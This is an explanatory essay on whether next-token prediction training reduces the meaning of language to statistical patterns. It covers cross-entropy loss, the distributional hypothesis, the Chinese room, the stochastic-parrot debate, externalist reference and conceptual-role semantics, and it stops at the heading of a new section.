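# Whether training language models on a prediction or cost function reduces the meaning of language to statistical patterns

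## How prediction training works and what the charge of reduction claims

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models. To make one, developers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They then run a training procedure that changes the weights to lower a number called the cost (or loss). They don't enter definitions of words or rules of grammar. For most of the training, the cost measures how badly the network predicts existing text.

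Some philosophers, linguists and computer scientists hold that this procedure reduces language to statistical patterns. They say it leaves out how words relate to things, what speakers intend, and how people use language to find out what they do not yet know. Their opponents reply that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, and that the training formula is a poor guide to what the finished system represents. The dispute is partly technical, about what the cost function measures, and partly philosophical, about what would count as meaning.

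### Tokens, predictions and weight updates

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers usually obtain the tokens by byte-pair encoding, originally a method for compressing files. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate it in *Large Language Models* with the string abcababc. The most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. Applied to a large body of English text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words get their own token. Rarer words break into pieces that need not match units of meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, splits "metaphysics"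 into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

In next-token prediction, the network receives the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, returns 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the cost, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the cost most steeply. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, describes this procedure, gradient descent, as a walk downhill in a landscape with one dimension for each weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about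 15 trillion tokens.

To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

### What the cost measures

Take a short story. *Mara puts a key in the blue box. While she is out, Tom moves the key to the red box and puts a letter in the blue box. Later he needs the key, so he opens the* ... Suppose the next word is "red" and that it is a single token.

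The cost of one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred (Vassar College course slides, 2025). If the logarithm is to base 2, the cost is measured in bits. When the token that occurred is "red", a model that gave it a probability of 0.25 has a cost of 2 bits, since 0.25 is one half squared. A probability of 0.5 gives a cost of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The cost for this token does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability between "blue", "door" and "window".

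The cost of a text is the sum of these numbers over all its tokens, and the training cost is the sum over all texts in the corpus, the collection of training text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives this as the standard definition, under its usual name of cross-entropy loss. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the summed cost is exactly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore also give the right probability to every complete letter, proof and detective story. Predicting the next token does not limit how far back or ahead the relevant regularities reach, because "next"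 describes only the order of the calculation.

How low can the cost go? Suppose that a certain kind of sentence ends in "heads" half the time and in "tails" the other half, and that a model gives "heads" 0.75 and "tails" 0.25. It incurs about 0.42 bits when "heads" occurs and 2 bits when "tails" does, which makes an average of about 1.21. A model that gave each word 0.5 would incur exactly 1 bit every time, and no model can average less. The excess of 0.21 bits measures how far the first model's probabilities lie from the true ones. In general, if p(x) is the true probability of a continuation x and q(x) is the model's, then

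expected cost = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = [−Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)] + [Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))].

The first bracket is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Training changes q but not p, so it can reduce only the second bracket. Baptista and colleagues therefore define training from the start as finding the weights that minimize this divergence.

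"True distribution" here means the distribution of the text that people produce. Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of it as fixed by all the text on Earth at a given moment, part of which developers collect, filter and reweight. The distribution has no direct connection with whether the text is true. If people often write a falsehood after a certain phrase, a model with a low cost gives that falsehood a high probability.

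The formula also assigns the same cost to any two programs that give the same probabilities to the same texts, however they arrive at those probabilities. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held intelligent conversations by looking up every possible exchange in a gigantic table. Such a table could reach the minimum cost, and so could a program that recorded where the key is and updated the record whenever someone in the story moved it.

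The complete table is too large to build in practice. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, calculates that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table of probabilities based on just the two preceding words needs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) entries, several thousand times the number of weights in GPT-3. A table based on all 37 words of the story about the key would need 10¹⁹⁰. Storing only the runs of words that occur in the corpus saves space, but the program then needs another way to handle new runs, and nearly every passage of this length is new. A trained network must therefore generalize somehow. Many partial shortcuts lie between the table and the faithful record of the key's location, and the objective alone does not determine which of them gradient descent will find. That also depends on the network's architecture, the training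 text and the length of training.

The best astronomical models with the Earth at the centre had the wrong mechanism, but Ladyman and Nefdt recall in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that these models predicted the motions of the planets to several significant figures. They conclude that successful prediction does not imply accurate representation, though they add that scientific realists take persistent success as a sign of it.

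Training on next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further using example answers, human judgements of which answer is better, or rewards assigned by a program, for instance when the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Post-training optimizes a different quantity, but that quantity is still a number, so the charge of reduction applies to this stage too.

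### The company words keep, and Chomsky's objection

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed probabilistic models of word sequences in the 1940s, before computers could make much use of them. In these models, the probability of a word depends on the one or two words before it. For the story about Tom, such a model uses only the words "opens the" and spreads probability across words such as "door", "window" and "box". It can't use the information that would favour "red", which appears more than fifteen words earlier.

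A second idea came from linguistics. Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, and J. R. Firth summed up the idea in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Ladyman and Nefdt mention two readings of it. The weaker is that a word's contexts are evidence about its meaning, and the stronger is that they make up its meaning. Most engineering needs only the weaker reading, but much of the philosophical argument depends on the stronger one.

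Neural networks combined the two ideas when they learned to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, by predicting words from their neighbours. Words with similar contexts received similar vectors, and simple arithmetic on the vectors solved some analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". These models gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a financial institution or the side of a river. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, removed that limitation in 2017 with a mechanism called attention, which lets the representation of each token draw on all the tokens before it. Through attention, the earlier text about Tom moving the key can affect the prediction after "opens the".

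Noam Chomsky objected to the statistical approach in 1957. The sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsensical but grammatical, and reversing its words makes it ungrammatical. He argued that both strings would be equally remote from English under a statistical model of the time, so grammar could not be a matter of frequency. At a 2011 MIT symposium, he criticized defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data".

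Norvig's essay is a reply to those remarks. He reads Chomsky as claiming, among other things, that statistical models simulate language in the wrong way, because people do not choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the first two in a table. Norvig agrees that people do not do this. But he argues that Chomsky rejects all probabilistic models because of the defects of one kind, which was by then fifty years old, and that linguistics needs a probabilistic model that also covers syntax, semantics, context and discourse. He answers the complaint that engineering success is irrelevant to science by arguing that such success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right.

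On grammar, the evidence has since supported Norvig. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys experiments in which researchers give a model a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Modern models make the verb agree with the subject "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". In one experiment, models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still made the verb agree when many words separated them. The objection that statistical learning cannot in principle pick up grammatical structure now looks very weak. However, these results don't answer an objection about meaning. Chomsky's sentence was grammatical but nonsensical, so a model can correctly distinguish it from its reversal without understanding what words mean.

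### Two senses of "statistical pattern"

The phrase "statistical pattern" has a narrow and a wide sense, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. In the narrow sense, it means surface co-occurrence, or which words tend to appear near which others and in what order. For example, "key" often appears near "lock". In the story about Mara and Tom, "blue" appears more often and more recently than "red", so a model limited to counts of this sort would probably favour "blue".

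In the wide sense, a statistical pattern is any regularity that a function can fit to data. Norvig's example is Newton's law of gravitation. Physicists estimate the gravitational constant by statistical inference from noisy measurements, so in his terms the law is a trained model, yet nobody concludes that Newton reduced the planets to statistics. Stories contain statistical patterns in the same sense. For example, when a character goes to fetch an object and knows where it is, the next words tend to name its location. This pattern is a fact about text, but it is hard to state without mentioning the object's location, and a function that fits it across many stories has to carry information about that location in some form.

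Pietsch argues that training on text alone could bring such regularities to light because language models apply a version of the method of difference, in which an experimenter varies one circumstance, holds the others fixed, and sees whether the outcome changes. A large corpus contains many near-variants of the same passage. Changing Tom to Peter leaves the last word of the story the same, but if Tom moves a coin and leaves the key where it was, the last word changes from "red" to "blue". With enough variants, gradient descent can separate the earlier words that affect the prediction from those that do not. Pietsch thinks the structure a model acquires this way represents relations in the world, provided the corpus is well chosen. He also cites Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI, for the stronger claim that good prediction leads a model to learn the hidden laws that generate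 its data.

The mathematics of the cost function does not establish that last claim. A model that copies whatever colour follows the last occurrence of "moves the key to the" also predicts "red", and its cost is just as low. Distinguishing it from a model that keeps track of the key requires changing the story, for instance by adding a sentence in which Mara swaps the contents of the two boxes. The copying rule still gives "red", although the key is now in the blue box.

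The sentence "language models learn only statistical patterns" is true in the wide sense but excludes almost nothing, since even tracking the state of a described situation would count as a statistical pattern. In the narrow sense, it is a substantive claim about what trained models contain and could be false. It is an equivocation to establish the claim in the wide sense and then draw conclusions from the narrow one.

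### Four claims in one charge

"Meaning" is no clearer than "statistical pattern". Four candidates recur in the debate:

- Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, as between "the key" and a particular piece of metal.
- Conceptual role is the place of a concept in a network of inferences, so that whoever has the concept of a key connects it with locks, with opening, and with being shut out.
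- Speaker meaning is what someone intends to convey on an occasion: Tom may say "It's in the red box" to tell Mara that she can fetch it herself.
- Use is what people do with an expression in the course of their activities, such as asking, warning or promising.

With these in hand, the charge that training on a cost function reduces language to statistics can be split into four separate claims.

- Claim 1 concerns the objective: the cost function contains no meaning.
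- Claim 2 concerns the outputs: the sentences that a model produces mean nothing, apart from what readers bring to them.
- Claim 3 concerns the internal representations: a model represents surface patterns among words and nothing of the situations that the words describe.
- Claim 4 concerns inquiry: a system made in this way loses the use of language for finding things out, where someone notices a gap in their knowledge and works out what to ask.

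The first claim is correct, as one can see from the formula. Software replaces each token with an arbitrary number before the network receives it ("induction" is 14355 for GPT-2), and exchanging all the numbers consistently would not change the definition of the cost. But the exchange preserves the relations among tokens, so this fact is less significant than critics think. The renumbered story about the key has the same structure, and its last token is just as hard to predict.

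None of the other three claims follows from the first. Claim 3 is about what trained models contain, which researchers can investigate by experiment. Claim 2 depends much more on which account of meaning one accepts. A model might keep perfect track of the boxes while its words refer to nothing, if reference requires a connection to real boxes that the model lacks. It might also lose track of the boxes while its words still refer to them, if words can get their reference from the people who use them. Claim 4 could be true even if claims 2 and 3 were both false, because a system could describe the situation correctly and answer every question about it without ever raising a question of its own.

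### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Critics often use the word "just" to move from claim 1 to the others. They argue that because a language model learned by predicting the next token, it is just a next-token predictor, and therefore cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. Critics who make it overlook post-training, which adjusts a model for purposes other than producing likely text. They also treat the training objective as a complete description of what the model does.

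A critic can avoid the first mistake by speaking only of base models. The second is more serious, and Millière and Buckner had already explained it in 2024. They point out that it would be absurd to argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. A true low-level description does not rule out a true higher-level one. They add that, to make the argument valid, a critic would need evidence that a system of hammers and strings, or of next-token predictions, is inherently incapable of the thing in question.

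This condition keeps the charge of fallacy from becoming a general defence of language models, because sometimes the evidence exists. Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies what different kinds of machine can compute, have proved that transformers cannot solve certain problems without changes to their design or to the way they are run. Millière and Buckner also accept that the objective and the training text plausibly constrain what a model can learn, and some researchers trace failures at counting words or reversing lists directly to token-by-token prediction. The comparison with the piano is also slightly too favourable to the defender, because anyone can hear that a piano produces harmony, but there is no agreed way to check whether a system grasps meaning.

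Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They criticize the computer scientist Murray Shanahan for calling next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about what these models do. (Shanahan was not denying the models' ability, since he added that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before.) Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone should stop at that level of description, when one could go lower and say that a model merely multiplies numbers. People don't describe models that way because the multiplication has a function, which is to predict tokens. But functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began to develop it as one. The standard version of WD-40 is still a water displacer, although many people use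 it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that job. A model that developers have further trained to answer questions resembles Play-Doh, in that its makers have developed it for a new function.

Their other argument is that prediction alone does not explain what a model can do. If one model is good at questions about baseball and another at baking advice, the fact that both predict tokens makes it hard to explain by prediction alone why the first can list the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot tell anyone how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to mention what each model has learned. This shows that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description. But Grzankowski and colleagues complete it with a learned network of associations among tokens, which a defender of claim 3 could accept.

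In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander identifies a confusion between three levels: an outer optimization process, an inner one, and the structures that the inner one builds. For humans, the outer process is evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction. The inner process, according to a theory in neuroscience called predictive coding, is the brain's constant effort to predict its next sensory input and to adjust its connections when the prediction fails. The result is a mind that can do arithmetic. For language models, the outer process is the work of companies seeking profit, the inner one is next-token prediction, and the result is whatever the trained weights compute. Someone working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction, although reproduction is the reason brains exist, and has no sense of predicting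 sensory input either. Alexander argues that, by the same reasoning, one cannot infer what a model computes from the objective that shaped it.

Alexander calls the popular form of his comparison "slightly off" because it pairs evolution, an outer process, with next-token prediction, an inner one. The corrected version compares token prediction with sensory prediction and relies on predictive coding, a theory that might be wrong or incomplete. Even without predictive coding, evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and build a capacity whose workings do not involve that thing. Alexander also suggests that brains and language models both probably contain world models and do something like ordinary thinking. The comparison supports this only by analogy, and sensory input differs from written text in ways that might be important. He leaves those differences for another occasion.

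Selection for reproduction produced mathematicians, but it also produced many organisms that cannot do mathematics. Training on prediction can likewise build a capacity of another kind, but that does not show that it has done so in any particular model. Two models with nearly equal values on the cost function could differ in whether anything inside them keeps track of the key. The argument from levels, like pointing out the redescription fallacy, rules out a bad inference but does not establish a conclusion of its own. Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly decline to say whether language models are sensitive to meaning, and they expect much of the answer to depend on whether one accepts the distributional hypothesis as a theory of meaning.

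## Whether words learned only from text can be about the world

A base model learns from its training text how words are used with other words. People, however, use the word "key" to talk about keys, and it isn't obvious how anyone could learn what a word refers to only from the words used around it. Since 1980, philosophers and linguists have offered several arguments that this is impossible. The supposed obstacle differs from argument to argument, and it is rarely the cost function.

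### The Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, which he cannot read. To choose which characters to send back, he follows an English rulebook that identifies characters only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer does not understand a language merely because it runs the right program, since a program also only matches symbols by rule.

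Critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, leave the room, and still not understand Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the program inside a robot with cameras, and he answered that the camera signals would reach him as more symbols. His argument depends on the premise that following rules for symbols can never amount to understanding, however elaborate the rules are and whatever the symbols are connected to.

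Anyone who accepts that premise has a reason to accept claim 2, that a model's sentences mean nothing apart from what readers bring to them. But that reason doesn't depend on prediction, since it applies equally to a program trained on video or written by hand. The Chinese room also doesn't support claim 3, that a model represents only surface patterns among words. Searle's rulebook for answering questions about Mara, Tom and the key might well include instructions to keep a written record of what is in each box.

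In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning if only other symbols define them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe his example of a learner who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses and building the rest from them. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

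Harnad's argument depends on the premise that the first words must get their meaning from outside language. For him, adding a camera could therefore be decisive, though Searle thought it would make no difference. Harnad's problem concerns what a model learns from, so a model that predicts the next token in a mixture of text and images is better placed to connect words to the world than a model trained on text alone with some other cost function.

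Access to images does not guarantee that a model will rely on them, though. Xie and Alanwar tested six models that take both pictures and text by giving them pictures and text that disagreed. The models shifted their answers towards whichever source was more reliable, but by less than an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B answers A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, but then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks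 and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller say that A, if she lived long enough, would then discover the deception.

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text gives a learner only form, the marks themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one of its two sides.
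4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The bear example is meant to illustrate the conclusion, but the octopus lacks more than contact with bears. It has also overheard only one pair of islanders, whereas a language model's training text contains camping guides, survivors' accounts and instructions for making spears. Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, which produced useless replies. Current chatbots readily give usable advice. They are not a clean test of text-only learning, because they have had post-training and have often learned from images, but the bear example has proved a poor prediction of what such systems would be able to say.

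Bender and Koller can still consistently say that an octopus that gave helpful advice would not understand it, because A supplies the meaning when she reads the advice and sharpens a stick. But then their argument has to rest on its premises, because the bear example can't show a lack of understanding if the octopus could pass every test of this kind and still not understand.

Anders Søgaard disputes the premise that nobody can learn the relation from one side. As Xie and Alanwar report, he argues that even reference is probably learnable from raw text, because patterns of co-occurrence are similar across languages and across text and images. Suppose that the words for colours stand to one another in text much as the colours themselves do in vision, with "orange" between "red" and "yellow". Then there may be only one good way to pair the words with the colours, much as there is only one good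 way to lay a map without place names over a coastline. This is an appealing idea, but someone has to have the coastline. A text-only model has the map, and what Søgaard's argument shows most clearly is that pairing would be easy for a system that also had the other side. (Mathematicians have proved some results about how much text alone can determine, which depend on the kind of language in question.)

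### What "stochastic parrot" was meant to cover

Bender returned to the subject in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the problems with ever larger models, including their environmental damage and the biases in text taken from the internet. In a short passage, the paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability.

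According to the same passage, no communicative intention, model of the world, or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text a model generates. The passage's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do this. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, notes the easy rebuttal that much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the text preserves only the form of that sharing, not the intention. He has more trouble with the claim about readers, because an entire industry now uses human ratings to adjust models to an imagined reader.

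Salvaggio's case for denying that a model's words can be about the world is weaker than he suggests. A model has never shared a thought with anyone, which is a reason to doubt that it has intentions, but not that something inside it keeps track of the boxes if doing so makes stories easier to predict. Salvaggio allows that a language model may have a model of "its own world", meaning the patterns of language in its training text. Claim 3 concerns whether those patterns include the state of a described situation.

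The word "parrot" wrongly suggests that language models merely copy text. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which models produced text that was not in their training data, and others that put a bound on how much models can memorize. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, agrees with the 2021 paper that language models do not understand, but he thinks "parroting" oversimplifies what they do, because they extract patterns of language use and recombine them in new ways. Novel sentences do not refute the 2021 paper's definition, which already describes recombining linguistic forms. The definition's word "haphazardly" is harder to defend, because each prediction depends on all of the preceding text.

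People have also stretched the phrase "stochastic parrot" well beyond its definition. In *artificial nor intelligent*, Hidde quotes it to support the view that chatbots are not intelligent, because they lack intentions, values and a sense of the world. The researcher David Manheim complained that people repeat the phrase without specifying the argument. Singal reports in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* that Manheim wrote a paper to separate the possible arguments and say which are valid. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published a post in 2026 whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. This is compatible with the original wording, which defined a language model, not AI in general. Salvaggio similarly reads the disputed sentence as a statement about what the generated text is grounded in, not about everything a company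 builds around a model, such as tools that store facts about the user.

In an interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender still holds that language models manipulate only form, not meaning. She says people overlook this because they experience the meaning of a familiar language directly. Readers automatically ask what an author was trying to convey, even when the text is synthetic. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this effect linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The effect explains why a model's sentences would seem meaningful even if they were not, but it is not evidence that they are meaningless. Freire and colleagues add that attributing a mental capacity to a machine is not necessarily a mistake.

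### Reference through a community of speakers

Bender and Koller assume that if a system has not learned how words connect with things, its words have no such connection. An influential tradition in the philosophy of language gives reasons to reject this assumption.

Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Saul Kripke asked his audience to suppose that Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. Someone who said "Gödel proved incompleteness" would then be saying something false about Gödel, not something true about Schmidt. So the name does not refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Kripke proposed instead that a name refers through a causal chain. Someone names a baby, and other people learn the name and pass it on, until it reaches speakers who know almost nothing about its bearer but still refer to him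 when they use it.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because his community includes people who can tell the difference. Philosophers call such theories externalist because part of what fixes a word's reference lies outside the speaker's head.

In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued, as Millière and Buckner summarize them, that a language model's words could refer to things as long as the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right causal history. The training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and each of those uses has a history that leads back to the thing. A model produces the name "Gödel" because people wrote about Gödel. By contrast, in an example of Putnam's, an ant happens to trace the outline of Winston Churchill in the sand. The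 ant has not depicted Churchill, because he had no part in producing the line. Software turns words into arbitrary numbers before a network receives them, but this doesn't prevent the words from referring, since a telegraph does much the same to words that still refer to things.

On this view, the octopus refers to bears when it taps out "bear". It knows as little about bears as Putnam did about elms, or even less, but ignorance does not prevent reference. The emergency on the island tests whether the octopus knows what to do about bears, not whether it can refer to them.

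The condition that a speaker belong to a community is essential, because a causal chain alone would also cover a real parrot that squawks "Gödel", and few people would say the parrot is talking about a logician. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did. Whether a model can meet that requirement, or refer to things without meeting it, is disputed. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald begin from a more modest position, on which a model is a cultural technology and its sentences inherit their meaning from human writing. They also point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for part of it. Inheritance does not cover that name, because no chain in the training text leads back to that part of the picture.

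If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they rebut claim 2 as far as reference is concerned, but they leave claim 3 untouched. A program that picks each word by looking only at the word before it, as one of Shannon's models did, also takes its names from human writing, so by the same reasoning its "Gödel" might refer to Gödel. Reference in this sense requires so little of a machine that it is almost no evidence of what the machine can represent.

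In a rejoinder in *Computational Linguistics* (June 2026), Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but object to generalizing from those to reference in language models as a whole. That class leaves out many words, including "later" and "so" in the final sentence of the story about the key, "Later he needs the key, so he opens the red box", because nobody ever stood in front of an object and gave it either name.

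Baggio and Murphy write as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on concepts and grammar in the speaker's mind, not on links between words and objects. Chomsky, the best-known internalist, observed that a speaker can call London ugly, unhappy and polluted, and propose to rebuild it somewhere else. No single object is a set of buildings, a population and a body of air, and could also survive being moved a hundred miles. So the word "London" does not seem to be a label for an object, although people can use it to refer in many ways.

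This weakens the externalist answer to claim 2, but it is also a problem for Bender and Koller. If human words do not get their meaning by being attached to things, a model's words can't be meaningless just because they lack that attachment. An internalist who denies that language models' words have meaning has to show that the models lack the right concepts, and whether they do depends on what training has produced inside them.

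### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. Millière and Buckner report two of their examples, "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful even though nobody can point to justice and there are no perpetual motion machines. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" knows that such a machine would run forever without fuel and that it is physically impossible. According to conceptual-role semantics, the expression gets its meaning from these connections with other concepts. Text is rich evidence about the connections because the people who wrote it were using the concepts. If training gives a model internal states that stand in the same relations to one another, the model has the concepts too.

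The examples show that an expression can have a meaning without a referent, but not that expressions could have meanings if none of them had a referent. Harnad could reply that people have seen motion and machines, so they can understand "perpetual motion machine" by combining familiar ideas, just as someone who has never seen a zebra can understand "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". "Justice" is harder for him to explain, though children probably learn a good deal about it from seeing cake divided fairly or unfairly.

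Better support comes from people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. So language can convey a surprising amount about the appearance of things the learner has never seen. But blind people can also touch and hear a cat, and they learned their first words among other people, so their case doesn't show that text alone could convey everything. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index in a shared codebook. They argue that text contains the indices and the relations among them, while the content of each entry comes from the senses, so a text-only model has to infer that content from neighbouring entries.

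Philosophers objected to conceptual-role semantics long before anyone applied it to language models. One objection is that it leads to holism. If the meaning of "key" consists of all its connections, then learning that hotels now use plastic cards changes the meaning of "key", and also of "lock", "door" and every other word in the network. No two people would mean the same thing by any word. Data that Xie and Alanwar cite make this more plausible. Among 100 people, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts of "penguin", and each person assumed that others shared theirs. A defender can require only similar roles instead of identical ones, but then has to say how similar they must be. The problem is as serious for people as for models, so it counts against the theory and not against models in particular.

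Truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true, are also hard to derive from a network of concepts. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water", drink it, and draw the same conclusions about it as people on Earth do about their water. The word has the same role on both planets but is true of different stuff, so its role alone doesn't determine what it is true of. Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, himself questioned whether conceptual role is content or only helps to determine it. The obvious repair is to let the network supply one part of meaning and the word's causal history supply the other. Both replies are then needed, the externalist one to explain what a model's "water" is true of and the conceptual-role one to explain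 what the model grasps about it.

The third difficulty, which Millière and Buckner consider the most critical, is that next-token prediction teaches a model correlations, while conceptual roles consist of inferences. "Salt" and "pepper" often appear together in text, but the presence of salt implies nothing about pepper. "Tom moved the key to the red box" does imply that the key is no longer in the blue one. Anyone who accepts the first statement and denies the second has made a mistake, and a correlation cannot be mistaken in that way. Millière and Buckner ask whether a model trained on correlations really has the inferential roles or only simulates them without the normative force. They add that Block's theory required the network to connect sensory input with behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

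The conceptual-role reply depends on the premise that trained models contain the right relations. Researchers can test part of this, for example with stories in which the usual word associations suggest the wrong answer. Even a perfect score would not settle the normative question of whether the model is bound by the rules of inference or merely conforms to them. The reply therefore rebuts claim 2 only if claim 3 is false, which makes it a more ambitious and riskier defence than the externalist one.

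### How far the surrounding words can replace the situation

When engineers say that a language model uses context, they mean the text around a word. Durt calls this the co-text and uses "context" much more broadly, to include the co-text, the situation, the purpose of speaking, and what the people involved know, feel and have done before. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm. Sometimes the co-text is enough to tell which, because the next sentence makes it clear, but sometimes a listener can tell only from the look on the speaker's face.

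The computer scientist Christopher Manning observes that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai still learns something from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. For that person, the word is now connected to India, reed instruments and playing music. Manning concludes that understanding meaning consists of understanding networks of connections among linguistic forms, and that language models therefore learn meanings, though partial ones.

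Durt replies that the explanation works only for a listener who already understands "oboe" or "India". Somebody who knew "shehnai" only through its relations to other words, and knew those only through their relations to yet others, would be in the same position as the person in the Chinese room. A child learning the word "cat", by contrast, already knows the furry animal and has some experience of communicating without words, so a single example can be enough. Durt concludes that language models do not understand language at all. He considers it a better question how far computing with co-text can make up for the missing context.

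He argues that co-text, the surrounding words, can replace much more of the context than most people expected, though not all of it, because nobody could write all of it down. Users supply some of the context when they write a prompt and interpret the reply. The patterns in the text also supply some, because people produced them while using language in the world. In his view, those who call language models parrots often miss this because they assume that words connect with the world only by standing for things in it. People also use words to greet, warn, joke and bargain, and these activities leave patterns in writing too.

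Up to this point Durt's account fits the evidence better than the image of a parrot does. He goes further in claiming that sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, because a language model would receive their data as more co-text. Salvaggio similarly doubts that much changes at the level of meaning when a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, because the chatbot gets the state of the train as text. But a passenger who checks the timetable on her phone also gets the state of the train as text, and she has found out something about a train. The brain receives only nerve impulses, so if signals from a camera are mere co-text for a machine, Durt needs to explain why signals from an eye are more than that for a person. He answers that things already have meaning for people before they learn to speak. His argument for claim 2 depends on this premise, and facts about cost functions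 can neither establish nor refute it, because it is about what living in a world involves.

The practical limits of co-text are easier to see. The story about Mara and Tom is written for readers who were not there, so it mentions everything they need: the boxes, their colours, and who moved what. Most writing does this to some degree, which helps explain why a system trained on writing can do so well without sharing anyone's situation. But people talking in the same room can leave out what they can both see. If Tom reaches for the blue box and Mara says "Not that one", he knows at once which box she means, while a model that receives only her three words can't tell.

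## Whether meaning needs a speaker with intentions

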